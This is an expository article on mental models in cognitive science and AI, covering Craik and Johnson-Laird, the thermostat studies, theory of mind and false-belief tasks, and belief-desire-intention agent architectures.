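# Mental models in agents: representing one's own and others' beliefs, goals and intentions, and planning with them

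## What is a mental model?

A mental model is an internal representation of some part of the world that an agent can use to understand that part and predict what it will do. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The term "mental model" comes from cognitive science, where psychologists use it to explain how people draw conclusions, how they learn to operate machines, and why many people make the same mistakes. Much of the early research dealt with physical things such as furnaces, electric circuits and falling balls. A mental model can also represent what another person, or the agent itself, believes, wants and intends to do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a similar concept, the world model, and some now want to extend it to minds.

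### Craik's hypothesis

The modern idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) took prediction to be one of the basic powers of thought and asked what kind of mechanism could predict. For example, an engineer can tell that a bridge will bear a train before anyone starts building it. In Craik's account, the engineer translates the physical situation into symbols such as words or numbers, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the physical bridge. This gives the same answer as building the bridge and driving a train over it, with much less effort.

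Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys and levers that added together oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output rose and fell as the tide would at a given place. Craik considered it a model, though it looked nothing like the sea, because it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered. He called this having a similar "relation-structure". He hypothesized that nervous systems do this too, with patterns of excitation in the brain that stand in for outside events and interact as those events would, but sooner. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out several actions there and take the best one, instead of having to learn from injuries.

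In Craik's 1943 account, an organism's model includes its own possible actions as well as external reality. Craik accepted that every model must fail somewhere, since it differs from the thing it imitates. He also admitted that the physiological evidence was thin at the time.

### Johnson-Laird: models of possibilities

Psychologists after Craik used "mental model" for two different things. Gentner's encyclopedia article *Mental Models, Psychology of* (2002) separates research on temporary structures in working memory, the small store that holds thoughts while people use them, from research on people's lasting knowledge of how things work.

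The work on temporary structures centres on the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Johnson-Laird and Ragni point out in *Reasoning about possibilities* (2024) that Craik thought people reason by verbal rules. For decades most psychologists likewise assumed that the mind contains something like a logical calculus. Johnson-Laird claims that people reason with the models themselves. Someone who hears a description builds a model of each possibility it allows. Each model is iconic, meaning that its parts stand in the same relations as the parts of the situation. A person who hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the knife builds something like a row of three objects, and can read off that the fork is left of the knife without any rule about what "left of" implies.

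Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, works through a short inference about retirement. Suppose a worker says that either the market will improve or she won't be able to retire, but not both. Then she adds that she will be able to retire. A listener builds two models of her first remark:

- the market improves
- she does not retire

Her second remark rules out the model in which she does not retire. Only the model in which the market improves remains, so the listener concludes that the market will improve. He reaches this conclusion by picturing the possibilities and eliminating one, without needing the logical form of her sentences.

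Both models are incomplete. If the market improves, then it is false that she can't retire, so a complete model of that possibility would include her retiring, but the listener leaves this out. Johnson-Laird's principle of truth is that people represent the parts of a statement that are true in a given possibility and omit the parts that are false. This reduces the load on working memory, and it does no harm in the retirement case.

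It does a good deal of harm in the following problem about a hand of cards. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- The hand has a king or an ace, or both.
- The hand has a queen or an ace, or both.
- The hand has a jack or a ten, or both.

In an experiment that Johnson-Laird reports, participants were told that only one of several statements about a hand of cards was true. One statement said that the hand contained a king or an ace, and another that it contained a queen or an ace. Asked whether there could be an ace in the hand, 95% said yes. In fact there couldn't, because an ace would make both statements true. Johnson-Laird's explanation is that people take the king-or-ace statement, picture an ace, and don't consider that the queen-or-ace statement would then have to be false. Across a set of such problems, participants gave the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 91% on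 control problems where the same shortcut leads to the right answer. The control score makes it unlikely that they simply misunderstood the task, but it doesn't prove Johnson-Laird's explanation. Johnson-Laird and Ragni acknowledge that Koralus and Mascarenhas explain errors of this type with a version of mental model theory in which people treat each premise as raising a question and look for its answer.

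If people reason by building models, inferences should also get harder as the number of models grows. Johnson-Laird describes experiments in which people combined two "or" statements about who was in which city. Princeton students drew the correct conclusion about 75% of the time when the statements together left two possibilities open, and less than 30% of the time when they left five. For members of the general public, the figures were just over 20% and under 5%. The most common conclusions fitted only one of the possibilities, as if people had built a single model. Johnson-Laird and Ragni distinguish these quick, intuitive models from slower, more effortful deliberative ones, in which a reasoner spells out what is false as well as what is true and can catch the mistake.

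### Gentner, Stevens and Norman: knowledge of how things work

In 1983, Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models*, and Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a different book with the same title. Their contributors studied what people know about particular things, such as circuits, calculators, moving objects and navigation between Micronesian islands. Models of this kind last for years. People use them to judge whether spilled water will reach the edge of a table, or to say without hesitation that a potato will fly further than a potato chip, though few have ever thrown either.

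Mental models seem to affect how people reason, not only how they talk. Gentner and a co-author tested this with electricity. Some people think of current as water flowing through pipes, and others think of it as a crowd moving through corridors. In the water model, a battery is a pump, and it is easy to work out what two pumps will do, but resistors are harder to reason about. In the crowd model, a resistor is a gate, which is easy to picture, but a battery has no natural counterpart. Gentner reports that when both groups made predictions about simple circuits, people with the water model were more accurate about combinations of batteries, and people with the crowd model were more accurate about combinations of resistors.

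The best-known example comes from research on the household thermostat. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and inferred that they had two models of the device. According to the feedback model, which engineers endorse, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it at the chosen setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting does not warm the room faster. According to the valve model, the dial works like a tap, and turning it further makes more heat come out. Kempton estimated from a few small surveys that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve model.

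The two models should lead to different habits. A person with the feedback model has reason to touch the dial only when he wants a different temperature, while a person with the valve model has to keep adjusting it to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Kempton looked for these habits in automatic recordings of thermostat settings, which researchers at Princeton University had collected over two years from 26 identical townhouses in New Jersey. In one house the setting changed mainly when people got up, went out, ate or went to bed, and sometimes stayed the same for days. In another it changed at least once an hour while anyone seemed to be awake, and ranged from 61 to 85 °F over the two years.

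Gentner later wrote that the records fitted the two models nicely, but Kempton was more careful. He presented records from two of the 26 houses and had no interviews with the people who lived in them, so the link between frequent dial changes and a valve model is a hypothesis. He noted that disagreement within a household over the right temperature could produce the same record. His interviews contain the opposite mismatch. A man he calls Bill fully held the valve model and was sure that a high setting would warm the house sooner. But he also felt that using a high setting was sinful, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he ultimately wanted and sat in the cold until the house reached it. Automatic records of his settings could not have distinguished him from someone with the feedback model.

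Kempton also doubted that the incorrect valve model served people badly. People who think of the dial as a valve turn it up in cold weather, which helps in a draughty house, and they correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel. One informant's husband reasoned from the feedback model that a lower night setting would save nothing, because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house in the morning. He overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat.

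Mistakes can have far worse consequences than wasted fuel. Gentner's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In her account, the operators noticed early on that the reactor's coolant water was at high pressure. They took this to mean that there was too much coolant, and pumped large amounts off. In fact there was dangerously little, and the water was turning to steam, which pushed the pressure up. High pressure was compatible with either too much coolant or too little, but the operators considered only the first explanation, much as the participants in Johnson-Laird's experiments settled on a single possibility. Gentner suggests that the operators might have acted differently if the other model had been available to them.

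### What mental models are like

Mental models are heavily simplified, whichever tradition one starts from. In Johnson-Laird's theory, reasoners leave out what is false. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the opening chapter of Gentner and Stevens's book, Donald Norman describes people who did sums on pocket calculators with models that left out most of the mechanism. They pressed the clear button several times before each new problem, even on machines that needed no clearing, because one rule that works on every calculator is easier to remember than a separate rule for each. Norman observed more generally that people will do extra physical work to save mental work.

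People can also run a model in their minds to see what happens. This property interested Craik, but it is weaker in practice than his example of the engineer suggests. Norman judged people's ability to run their models to be severely limited. Gentner reviews studies indicating that people simulate a device while it is new to them and later just recall the outcome. She also cites evidence that lasting knowledge of causes shapes the temporary models people build in working memory, so the two traditions may be describing different stages of one process.

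Many mental models are wrong and hard to correct. When researchers ask college students what path a ball will take if someone whirls it on a string and lets go, a fair proportion say it will curve, as though it kept some of its circular motion. It actually flies off in a straight line. Even students who have studied physics for a few years make this mistake.

One person can hold models that contradict each other. Novices in a study of evaporation explained a towel drying in the sun and a puddle disappearing in completely different ways, and saw no connection between the two. Bill, in Kempton's study, was asked about his parents' furnace and had to explain why it switched itself on and off at night. He worked out a feedback mechanism on the spot, but seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten it. If Johnson-Laird is right that each model represents a coherent possibility, such contradictions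 occur between models, not within them. *What are mental models?*, an introduction on the theory's website, compares models to an architect's blueprints, because nobody can draw a building whose basement is above its roof.

Psychologists distinguish mental models from similar structures in memory, such as schemas and scripts. A schema is a general structure of beliefs about some kind of thing. A script is a schema for a sequence of events, such as sitting down, ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. A diner can use a mental model of how a restaurant works to infer what will happen if the cook walks out, but the script would be little help because it has a fixed order and allows few inferences beyond it. Gentner also distinguishes mental models, though less sharply, from folk theories, which tend to cover a whole domain such as biology.

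### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Some everyday words for describing a mind have slightly stricter meanings here. A belief is something an agent takes to be true, though it may be false. A desire is a state the agent would like, and a goal is a desire it is pursuing. An intention is a course of action the agent has committed to. Planning means working out, before acting, which actions would lead to the goal.

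Suppose a man comes home to a cold house. He desires both warmth and a small gas bill. Tonight he pursues warmth, which makes it his goal. He believes that the thermostat works like a valve, so when he plans, he concludes that the highest setting will heat the house fastest. He forms the intention to turn the dial to 85 now and back down in half an hour. He could drop that intention and keep the goal, for instance by putting on a sweater. His plan is sensible given his belief. To predict where the dial will be in five minutes, a neighbour would need to know what the man believes about furnaces, but not how furnaces work.

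### World models in AI

In AI, a world model predicts the next state of the environment from its current state and an action. Outcomes are seldom certain, so researchers usually write the model as p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses this definition. In an ordinary world model, the state is a physical description of where things are, how big they are and what they are made of.

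*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes how agents such as robots, on-screen characters and assistants in smart glasses plan with a world model. The agent considers several sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and scores the predicted results by a measure such as their distance from the goal. It carries out only the first step of the best-scoring sequence, then observes the world again and repeats the process. In one system for a robot arm, the model converts camera images into lists of numbers that summarise the scene, and predicts how those numbers will change as the gripper moves, rather than predicting every detail of what the camera will see. The planner then searches for the movements whose predicted numbers are closest to those for the goal.

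This is very nearly Craik's procedure for the bridge. It fits Johnson-Laird's theory less well, since *What are mental models?* says that probability distributions are not mental models, because each mental model represents a single possibility. Agents use world models and mental models for the same purpose. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that any agent capable of multi-step tasks must contain some form of world model.

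A purely physical world model leaves out people's beliefs, so it can fail to predict what they will do. Suppose a woman has left her cup on the shelf but thinks it is in the drawer. A robot with a good physical model can predict that the drawer will not contain the cup, but not that she will look there, because her belief is not part of the physical state it models. Fung and colleagues therefore propose giving AI agents a "mental world model" as well, which represents a person's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. They regard it as essential for theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states. With it, the robot could notice that the woman is mistaken, predict where she will look, and tell her where the cup is.

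Liu and colleagues put the proposal into mathematical form. The state contains the agent's memory and observations as well as its physical surroundings. Some observations are introspective, where the agent registers its own beliefs, goals or feelings, and retrieving a memory counts as an action. The agent's next state depends on its current state, its actions, and the actions of other agents within its view. An outside observer has no access to the agent's introspection and has to infer its internal state from behaviour.

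In the older term "mental model", "mental" describes where the model is, while in "mental world model" it describes what the model is about. A person's model of a thermostat is in her mind but is not about minds, whereas a robot's model of her mind is in a machine. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction, reserving "mental world model" for models that engineers design so that a computer can represent human mental states. The contents of the state are still loosely defined. Fung and colleagues also give a longer list, which includes attention, memory and beliefs about other people's mental states, and say that designers may adapt it to the application.

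Psychologists had counted minds among the things people model long before this. Norman opened his 1983 chapter by saying that people form mental models of themselves and of the things they interact with, and in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things* he listed models of "themselves, others, the environment" and the things people use. One of his calculator users had a model of herself that governed nearly everything she did with the machine. She knew the calculator had a memory that could have held her intermediate results, but she wrote them down on paper because she expected to lose track of what the clear button erased and to wipe the memory by mistake.

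## How does a mental model differ from theory of mind?

A mental model is a representation of anything, including a person's mind. Theory of mind is the capacity to form mental models only of minds, representing what a particular person believes, wants and intends. Not everyone uses the terms this way, partly because researchers disagree about how the capacity works.

### Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee

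Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about chimpanzees. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if he attributes mental states to himself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and attributing them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. They showed her videos of a man in a cage who was trying to get bananas that were out of reach. In one video the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another a box full of cement blocks stood in the way. The trainer paused each video near the end, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so he could not give her hints. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three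 mistakes were on the problem with the cement blocks. In later tests she matched a key to a man locked in a cage, and a burning paper wick to a man shivering beside a heater that had gone out.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the man wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. They also considered simpler explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it, or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done. To test the second explanation, which they called the empathy view, they filmed the banana problems with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer and a man she showed no affection for. She chose the solution all eight times for the trainer, but only twice out of eight for the other man. The other six times she chose a failure or an accident for him, such as falling over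 the box. If she had been choosing what she would do herself, the actor should not have mattered.

This is better evidence that Sarah attributed goals than that she attributed beliefs. She knew how to reach a banana, and she could have chosen the right photograph without considering whether the man knew how to as well. Premack and Woodruff tested whether she expected a small child to make more mistakes than an adult. She chose the correct solution five times out of six for each, but this was inconclusive because the tasks were easy enough for a child of four and a half. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the subsequent research and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

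### The false belief task

False beliefs are important because they separate what a person thinks from what is true. If a woman knows where her keys are, anyone else who knows can predict where she will look without thinking about her mind, but if she is mistaken, they have to take her belief into account. In a false belief task, the participant has to predict the behaviour of someone whose belief is out of date.

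Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known version of the false-belief test in 1983. In one of their stories, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. Children who hear the story have to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. According to the results reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both stories they heard, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

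Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories so that the main character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Children who had understood his false belief usually realised that he would send the friend to the old location and the rival to the new one, where the object really was.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used a simpler version with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at first, to check that the child has followed the story. Of 27 typically developing preschool children, 23 passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. But 16 of 20 autistic children failed, although the autistic group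 had a higher average mental age than the group with Down's syndrome.

Every child answered the two control questions correctly, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind, though they noted that four of the autistic children they tested seemed to. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) point out in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that other researchers later challenged the link with autism.

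Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies to trace how performance changes with age. Children aged two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At three years and eight months they were right half the time, and a year after that about three quarters of the time. The youngest children consistently said that the person would look where the object really was, whereas guessing would have made them right about half the time. It made no significant difference whether the story was about a doll or a real person, or whether the question was about what the person would think, say or do. Some changes did help, such as presenting the move as a deliberate trick, but they helped at every age, and children still improved between three and five.

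A child may fail the task for other reasons. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow the actions of two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, and remember both locations. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, a meta-analysis of 102 studies by Devine and Hughes, found a moderate association between success on false belief tasks and executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and hold back an obvious response.

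Researchers have tried to avoid these demands by measuring where very young children look instead of asking them questions. A well-known experiment suggested that two-year-olds look in advance to where a mistaken person will search, but *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* lists many studies that failed to replicate it.

### Telling the capacity from the model

The difference between theory of mind and a mental model is clearest when an agent has one without the other. The people Kempton interviewed about their heating had mental models of a thermostat, but they did not have to attribute beliefs or desires to it. An animal with no theory of mind could still have a good mental model of its territory.

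A person can also have the capacity without a current model. Nearly every adult could think about what a stranger in another city believes, but has no model of the stranger's mind until they do. The same can be true of someone in the same room. Van der Meulen and colleagues imagine a hot office in which a colleague asks a man to open the window. He gets up automatically, because people open windows when it is hot. Then he notices that she is sitting closer to the window than he is, and starts to wonder why she asked him. He could have thought about her reasons from the beginning, but he starts to model her mind only at this point.

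*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the use of theory of mind into two steps. The agent first decides whether to think about other minds, and how deeply, and then works out what the others believe. A man who never wonders why his colleague asked a question fails at the first step. If he does wonder but reaches the wrong conclusion, he fails at the second.

Someone can have a working theory of mind and still form a wrong mental model of another person. Ho, Saxe and Cushman, in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, describe a man called Harold who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north parking lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace infers that he still believes it is in the north lot and predicts that he will go there. If someone has told Harold about the move without Grace knowing, her model of him and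 her prediction are wrong, but only because she lacks that information. Her reasoning is still sensible. Premack and Woodruff likewise asked only whether a chimpanzee attributed mental states, not whether its attributions were accurate.

An agent could even have a model of a mind without being able to produce one. A programmer could store in a robot the fact that a woman believes her cup is in the drawer, and write instructions for using it. The robot could then predict where she will look. But if it could not form beliefs about her beliefs, or revise them when she opens the drawer, it would be odd to credit it with theory of mind.

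### Rival definitions

Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*, report that researchers in human–robot interaction often use "mental model" and "theory of mind" interchangeably. Tabrez and colleagues define mental models as organised knowledge structures that let individuals interact with their environment, and theory of mind as an ability to attribute thoughts, desires and intentions to others. But when they classify the mental models that robots use, their standard type is a model of a human teammate, which the robot uses to infer the person's beliefs, intentions and goals. The terms probably merged because robots in this field need to model people more than anything else.

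Van der Meulen and colleagues use "theory of mind" for the capacity and "mentalisation" for the model it produces, an internal picture of someone's mental states. Wagner and colleagues, however, use "mentalizing" as another name for the capacity. Liu and colleagues treat theory of mind as the ability to reason about other minds, which a "mental world model" should capture.

Ho and colleagues define theory of mind as a causal model of the mind that specifies how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to cause actions and feelings. By this definition, a theory of mind is a mental model.

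These definitions are easier to reconcile if one separates a general model of how minds work from its application to one person. In the general model, which applies to anyone, people form beliefs from what they see and act on those beliefs to get what they want. To apply it to Harold, Grace fills in the details. He saw the truck in the north lot, so he believes it is there, and he wants Lebanese food, so he will walk north. Ho and colleagues call the general model a theory of mind, and van der Meulen and colleagues would call Grace's picture of Harold a mentalisation. The capacity allows her to get from the general model to that picture. She may no longer have her model of Harold by the end of lunch, but she will keep the general model for years, like the knowledge of how things work that Gentner studied.

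Researchers disagree about whether theory of mind requires a general model of minds. Ho and colleagues require one that represents causes as well as correlations, because they think people need such a model to plan how to change each other's minds. It should also be abstract enough to treat wanting ice cream and wanting a warm fire as two cases of wanting. Premack and Woodruff's definition requires only that an individual attribute mental states, by whatever means. Some philosophers doubt that people need a general model of minds at all.

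### Theory-theory and simulation theory

From the 1960s, most philosophers and psychologists assumed theory-theory, the view that people understand one another by applying an implicit theory. Its central principle is that beliefs and desires cause intentional actions. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed an alternative, simulation theory, in which a person uses her own mind as a stand-in for someone else's. One of Gordon's arguments, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, is that the brain already has a system for planning actions, so it would be wasteful to store a general theory of such systems as well.

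In Gordon's example, an observer sees a man walking towards a puddle and expects him to go round it. A theory-theorist could say she expects this because she knows that people want to stay dry and believe that puddles will get them wet. Gordon thinks she just treats the puddle as something to avoid, as she would if it were in her own path. She starts by assuming that the walker shares her beliefs and desires, and corrects this assumption where it turns out to be wrong. If the man is sprinting in a hundred-metre race, she can imagine wanting to win as well as wanting to stay dry, and her prediction may depend on whether it is a real race or just practice. Gordon compares the method to video compression, which saves space by storing only what changes from one frame to the next.

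The two theories describe Grace's model of Harold differently. In theory-theory, it is a general theory with Harold's details filled in. It can differ from her own mind as much as the theory allows, but it will be wrong if the theory is wrong, for example if she does not understand that beliefs can be false. In Gordon's version of simulation theory, her model of Harold is her own planning system running with altered inputs. She only has to keep track of where he differs from her, in this case that he does not know the truck has moved. If she overlooks a difference, she will attribute her own belief or desire to him. Either theory can explain why three-year-olds typically make the mistake of saying that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is. They may lack the concept of a false belief, or they may fail to correct for what they know themselves.

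Psychologists have looked for a better test by asking children about their own mistaken beliefs as well as other people's. An experimenter shows a child a crayon box that turns out to hold birthday candles. The child then says what someone who has not looked inside will think is in the box, and what she herself thought before she saw the candles. If children apply one general theory to everyone, the two questions should be about equally hard. If they understand other minds by way of their own, as simulation theory holds, they should learn to answer the question about themselves first. Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty between the questions, and considered this a problem for simulation theory.

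Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, carried out two meta-analyses and analyzed results from 1,231 children tested in his laboratory. In all three datasets, young three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, and older four-year-olds did better on the question about someone else. The effect is small. Sobel calculated that a study with 200 children in each age group would detect it less than half the time, so it is not surprising that earlier researchers missed it.

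The early advantage for questions about oneself fits simulation theory, but the later reversal does not follow from either theory. Sobel suggests that young children have some privileged access to their own beliefs. Once they understand that seeing the candles should change their mind, the question about themselves becomes a test of memory, and what they now know makes it harder to remember what they used to think. Gordon's version of simulation theory is arguably hard to test this way, because a child could reuse her planning system without noticing what she believes.

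It may not always be possible to separate simulation from theory-theory. Premack and Woodruff noted that a chimpanzee could simulate a three-year-old only if she knew what three-year-olds know, and having that knowledge seemed to them equivalent to having a theory of mind. Computer models have not settled the question either. Gordon notes that researchers who modelled how people infer goals from actions had theory-theory in mind, but acknowledged that simulation would explain their data just as well.

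### Behavioural and mechanistic claims

Theory-theory and simulation theory are both about what happens inside an agent that has theory of mind, which is much harder to establish than what the agent does. Van der Meulen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who opens a door for a colleague. She may have thought about what he wants and decided to stay in his good graces, or she may open doors for people out of habit. She uses theory of mind only in the first case, but she behaves the same way in both, so neither the colleague nor anyone watching can tell which it is.

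A behavioural claim about theory of mind is that an agent acts as if it attributed mental states to others, for instance by passing a false belief task. A mechanistic claim is that it does attribute them, and that this is why it acts as it does. Passing the task directly supports only the behavioural claim, whether the agent is a child, an ape or a large language model. Ho and colleagues point out that Grace could predict Harold's walk to the north lot without any model of his mind, just by having learned from experience that when he wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, some theorists explain infants' apparent success with nearly the same rule, that "people go to where they last saw something".

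New situations are a more informative test of theory of mind than familiar ones. If Grace has seen Harold arrive at an empty parking lot before, she can predict his reaction from experience. To predict what he will do if he finds a gorilla there, or his grandmother, she would need some idea of what he would believe and want. Ho and colleagues suspect that people use learned rules in familiar situations and theory of mind in unfamiliar ones. If they are right, an agent could have theory of mind and still pass a particular test without using it.

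Researchers have argued for decades about whether apes interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, in *Chimpanzee minds*, suggest that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already generalise about behaviour, and that humans later evolved an additional system for interpreting the same behaviour in terms of mental states. Humans and chimpanzees might then respond to others in similar ways for different reasons. Discover Wildlife describes a later experiment that is harder to explain this way. Great apes who had learned for themselves that a barrier was see-through expected an actor to behave as though he had seen through it. They could not have worked out that he could see from a rule about his visible movements. They seem to have used their own experience to infer his, much as simulation theorists would expect.

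Theory of mind may involve several mechanisms. Van der Meulen and colleagues doubt that people have anything like the separate "theory of mind module" that robot designers often add to their systems. They cite a review of 40 brain studies in which two regions were active most consistently during theory of mind tasks, but several others were active in more than half of the tasks, and many more in 20% to 40% of them. Working out that a patient is lying about his medicine may take rather different skills from working out that he is leaning to the right to reach a glass of water.

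## How does an agent represent its own beliefs, goals and intentions?

An agent can have a belief without representing that it has one. A robot that has stored "the parcel is in room 3", and drives there to fetch it, has a belief about the parcel. It represents that belief only if it also stores something like "I believe the parcel is in room 3, because a nurse told me so this morning". This record is a small model of the robot's own mind, and it lets the robot tell someone where its information came from, or go back to the nurse if the parcel is missing. Similarly, a program that runs through a fixed list of movements is arguably carrying out an intention, but it cannot check whether the list is still worth finishing unless it has a record of what the list is for.

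### Bratman: intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of what intentions are for in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He argued that an intention is a separate state with its own role in reasoning, whereas a common view at the time was that a woman who intends to visit Boston on Friday just wants to go and expects that she will. On Bratman's account, once she forms the intention, she treats the matter as settled. She stops comparing Boston with other destinations and starts thinking about means, such as which train to take and who will feed the cat. She also turns down a lunch at home on Friday without weighing its merits, because she cannot do both. A desire does not restrict her in this way, since she can want to be in two places at once.

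People don't have time to work out the best action afresh at every moment, so they decide some things in advance and build on those decisions. This makes them predictable. The woman can book a hotel because she can count on herself to go, and a friend in Boston can plan dinner around her visit. The joint intentions of teams extend this idea. The drawback is that she will sometimes stick to a plan she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it. Bratman accepted this, and held that what matters is whether her general habits of reconsidering are reasonable.

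### The belief-desire-intention architecture

Engineers turned Bratman's account into a design for computer programs. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses a system that schedules aircraft landings to explain why a program might need beliefs, desires and intentions. The system needs beliefs because no single reading covers the whole wind field, so it has to keep a record and update it. It needs desires to represent its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and the next at 19:01, which may not all be achievable together.

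Rao and Georgeff propose storing an agent's current course of action as an intention and reconsidering it only when something significant has changed. Under classical decision theory, the agent would recalculate the best action after every change. For a system that manages aircraft landings, this takes time away from landing aircraft, and the wind can shift before the calculation is finished. A conventional program has the opposite fault, because once started it runs to the end whatever happens.

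Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe the standard cycle in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. Suppose a hospital robot is taking a blood sample to the laboratory through the east corridor.

1. **Update beliefs.** The robot takes in sensor readings and messages, and reconciles them with what it already believes. It learns that a second ward has a sample ready.
2. **Generate options.** Given its beliefs and current intentions, it lists what it could pursue next, such as collecting the second sample or going to recharge.
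3. **Filter.** It discards options that it believes are unachievable or that conflict with its intentions. Recharging now would make the first sample late, so the robot rules that out. The second ward is on its way, so it forms the intention to stop there.
4. **Act.** It carries out the next step of an intention, such as driving to the end of the corridor.
5. **Reconsider.** It drops any intention that it has fulfilled or now believes to be impossible, and starts again.

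Rao and Georgeff's loop has nearly the same steps, except that the program collects new information from outside after it acts. They also defined beliefs, desires and intentions precisely in terms of possible worlds, each of which is a tree of branching futures. An agent that controls an approaching aircraft has one world for each wind speed it considers possible. The branches in each world are the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly. The agent's desires correspond to the branches that reach the airport at the required time, and its intentions correspond to only the best of those, for instance the ones that use the least fuel.

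Reasoning in this logic could take unlimited time, so working systems simplify it. The agent stores plain facts about the present and chooses from a library of ready-made plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions it requires, and a series of actions or subgoals. The agent represents its intentions as a stack of unfinished plans. For example, the hospital robot might have "get through the next door" on top of "reach the laboratory".

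When Rao and Georgeff wrote, a system of this kind with up to 70 or 80 agents was on trial at Sydney airport, using live radar data. They reported no figures for how well it scheduled landings. Their clearest measurement was of the time programmers needed to change the pilots' tactics in an air combat simulator, which fell from two months to less than a day after plans replaced the old rules.

### How firmly should an agent commit?

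Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment by what can make an agent give up an intention. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change, and drops an intention if it no longer believes it can fulfil it. An open-minded agent also lets its desires change, and drops intentions that no longer serve them.

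Suppose the hospital robot finds a locked fire door halfway down the east corridor. If it is blindly committed, it will not accept that the way is closed and will keep trying the door until somebody intervenes or its battery runs out. If it is single-minded, it accepts that the door is locked, drops the intention to use the east corridor, and finds on its next cycle that it can use the west corridor instead. An open-minded robot would do the same. If a nurse then cancels the blood test, the single-minded robot still delivers the sample, because it believes that it can reach the laboratory. The open-minded robot no longer has the desire to get the blood tested, so it turns back.

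In the Sydney system, the agent that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent did not recalculate. Rao and Georgeff did not think one strategy was right for every application.

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its world changes. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested this in a simulated grid where holes opened and closed at random, and an agent scored points by reaching a hole before it closed. Bold agents finished their whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents scored more when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were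 still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because they noticed sooner that a target had gone or a better one had appeared. Bold agents also improved if they reconsidered when their target disappeared.

An ideal agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't know this for certain without deliberating, so in practice it has to rely on warning signs that are quick to check, such as a closed hole or a locked door.

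### Memory, instructions and plans in language-model agents

Many recent agents are built around a large language model, an AI system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) matches the parts of these agents to the beliefs, desires and intentions of the older design. The agent's beliefs are in its memory, which includes working notes, logs of earlier cases and documents it can search. Its desires are the user's instructions, along with constraints such as budgets and safety rules. Its intentions are its written plan and its pending tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something.

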